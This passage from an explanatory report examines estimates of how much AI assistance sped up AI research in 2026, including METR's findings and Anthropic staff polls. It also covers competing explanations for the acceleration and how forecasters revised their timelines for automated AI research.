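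The match between ten and 12 is encouraging, but neither number is well supported. Ten depends on a simple model with assumed weights, and 12 depends on people's impressions of their own work. In an informal poll of 130 staff in the spring, Anthropic found a speed-up of about four, but warned that such quick answers were unreliable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require staff to be about 40 times as productive. If that estimate is right, even a 12-fold gain would be far too small to double progress.

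Other explanations remain possible. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring, according to dprkay. One considered it the biggest factor and the other put it among the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a different cause unrelated to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted it.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for the same amount of effort. But it concludes that if most of the acceleration came from AI assistance, extra labour can roughly double the pace of progress even when the supply of computing power grows no faster than before. That would contradict economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour, though the shortage could still become a serious limit later.

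The explanations lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, progress should slow as its share of spending stops rising. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce. If larger pretraining was the main cause, progress should jump occasionally, when a company introduces a bigger type of model, and continue at its ordinary pace in between.

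### Forecasters who expected less

Several people who study AI progress expected much less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both figures are below METR's 95 percent confidence interval.

METR's figures also surprised the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had moved to slower forecasts since publishing their scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates the figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI assistance alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group expected this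 in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

Before the November assessment, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, because of progress on large software projects whose results are easy to check. It also forecast that the 50 percent time horizon for such projects would reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, far longer than for ordinary work.

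Cotra admitted in March that she had underestimated AI again. METR's collection then contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

These revisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because the forecasters read one another's work and rely on many of the same measurements. Several changed their minds within a week of METR's report, though they could not see most of its evidence. *AI 2027* also shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on the measure. The scenario was five months too slow by METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research. But Naam compared it with work inside OpenAI and Google and concluded that it overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of task that agents can reliably complete.
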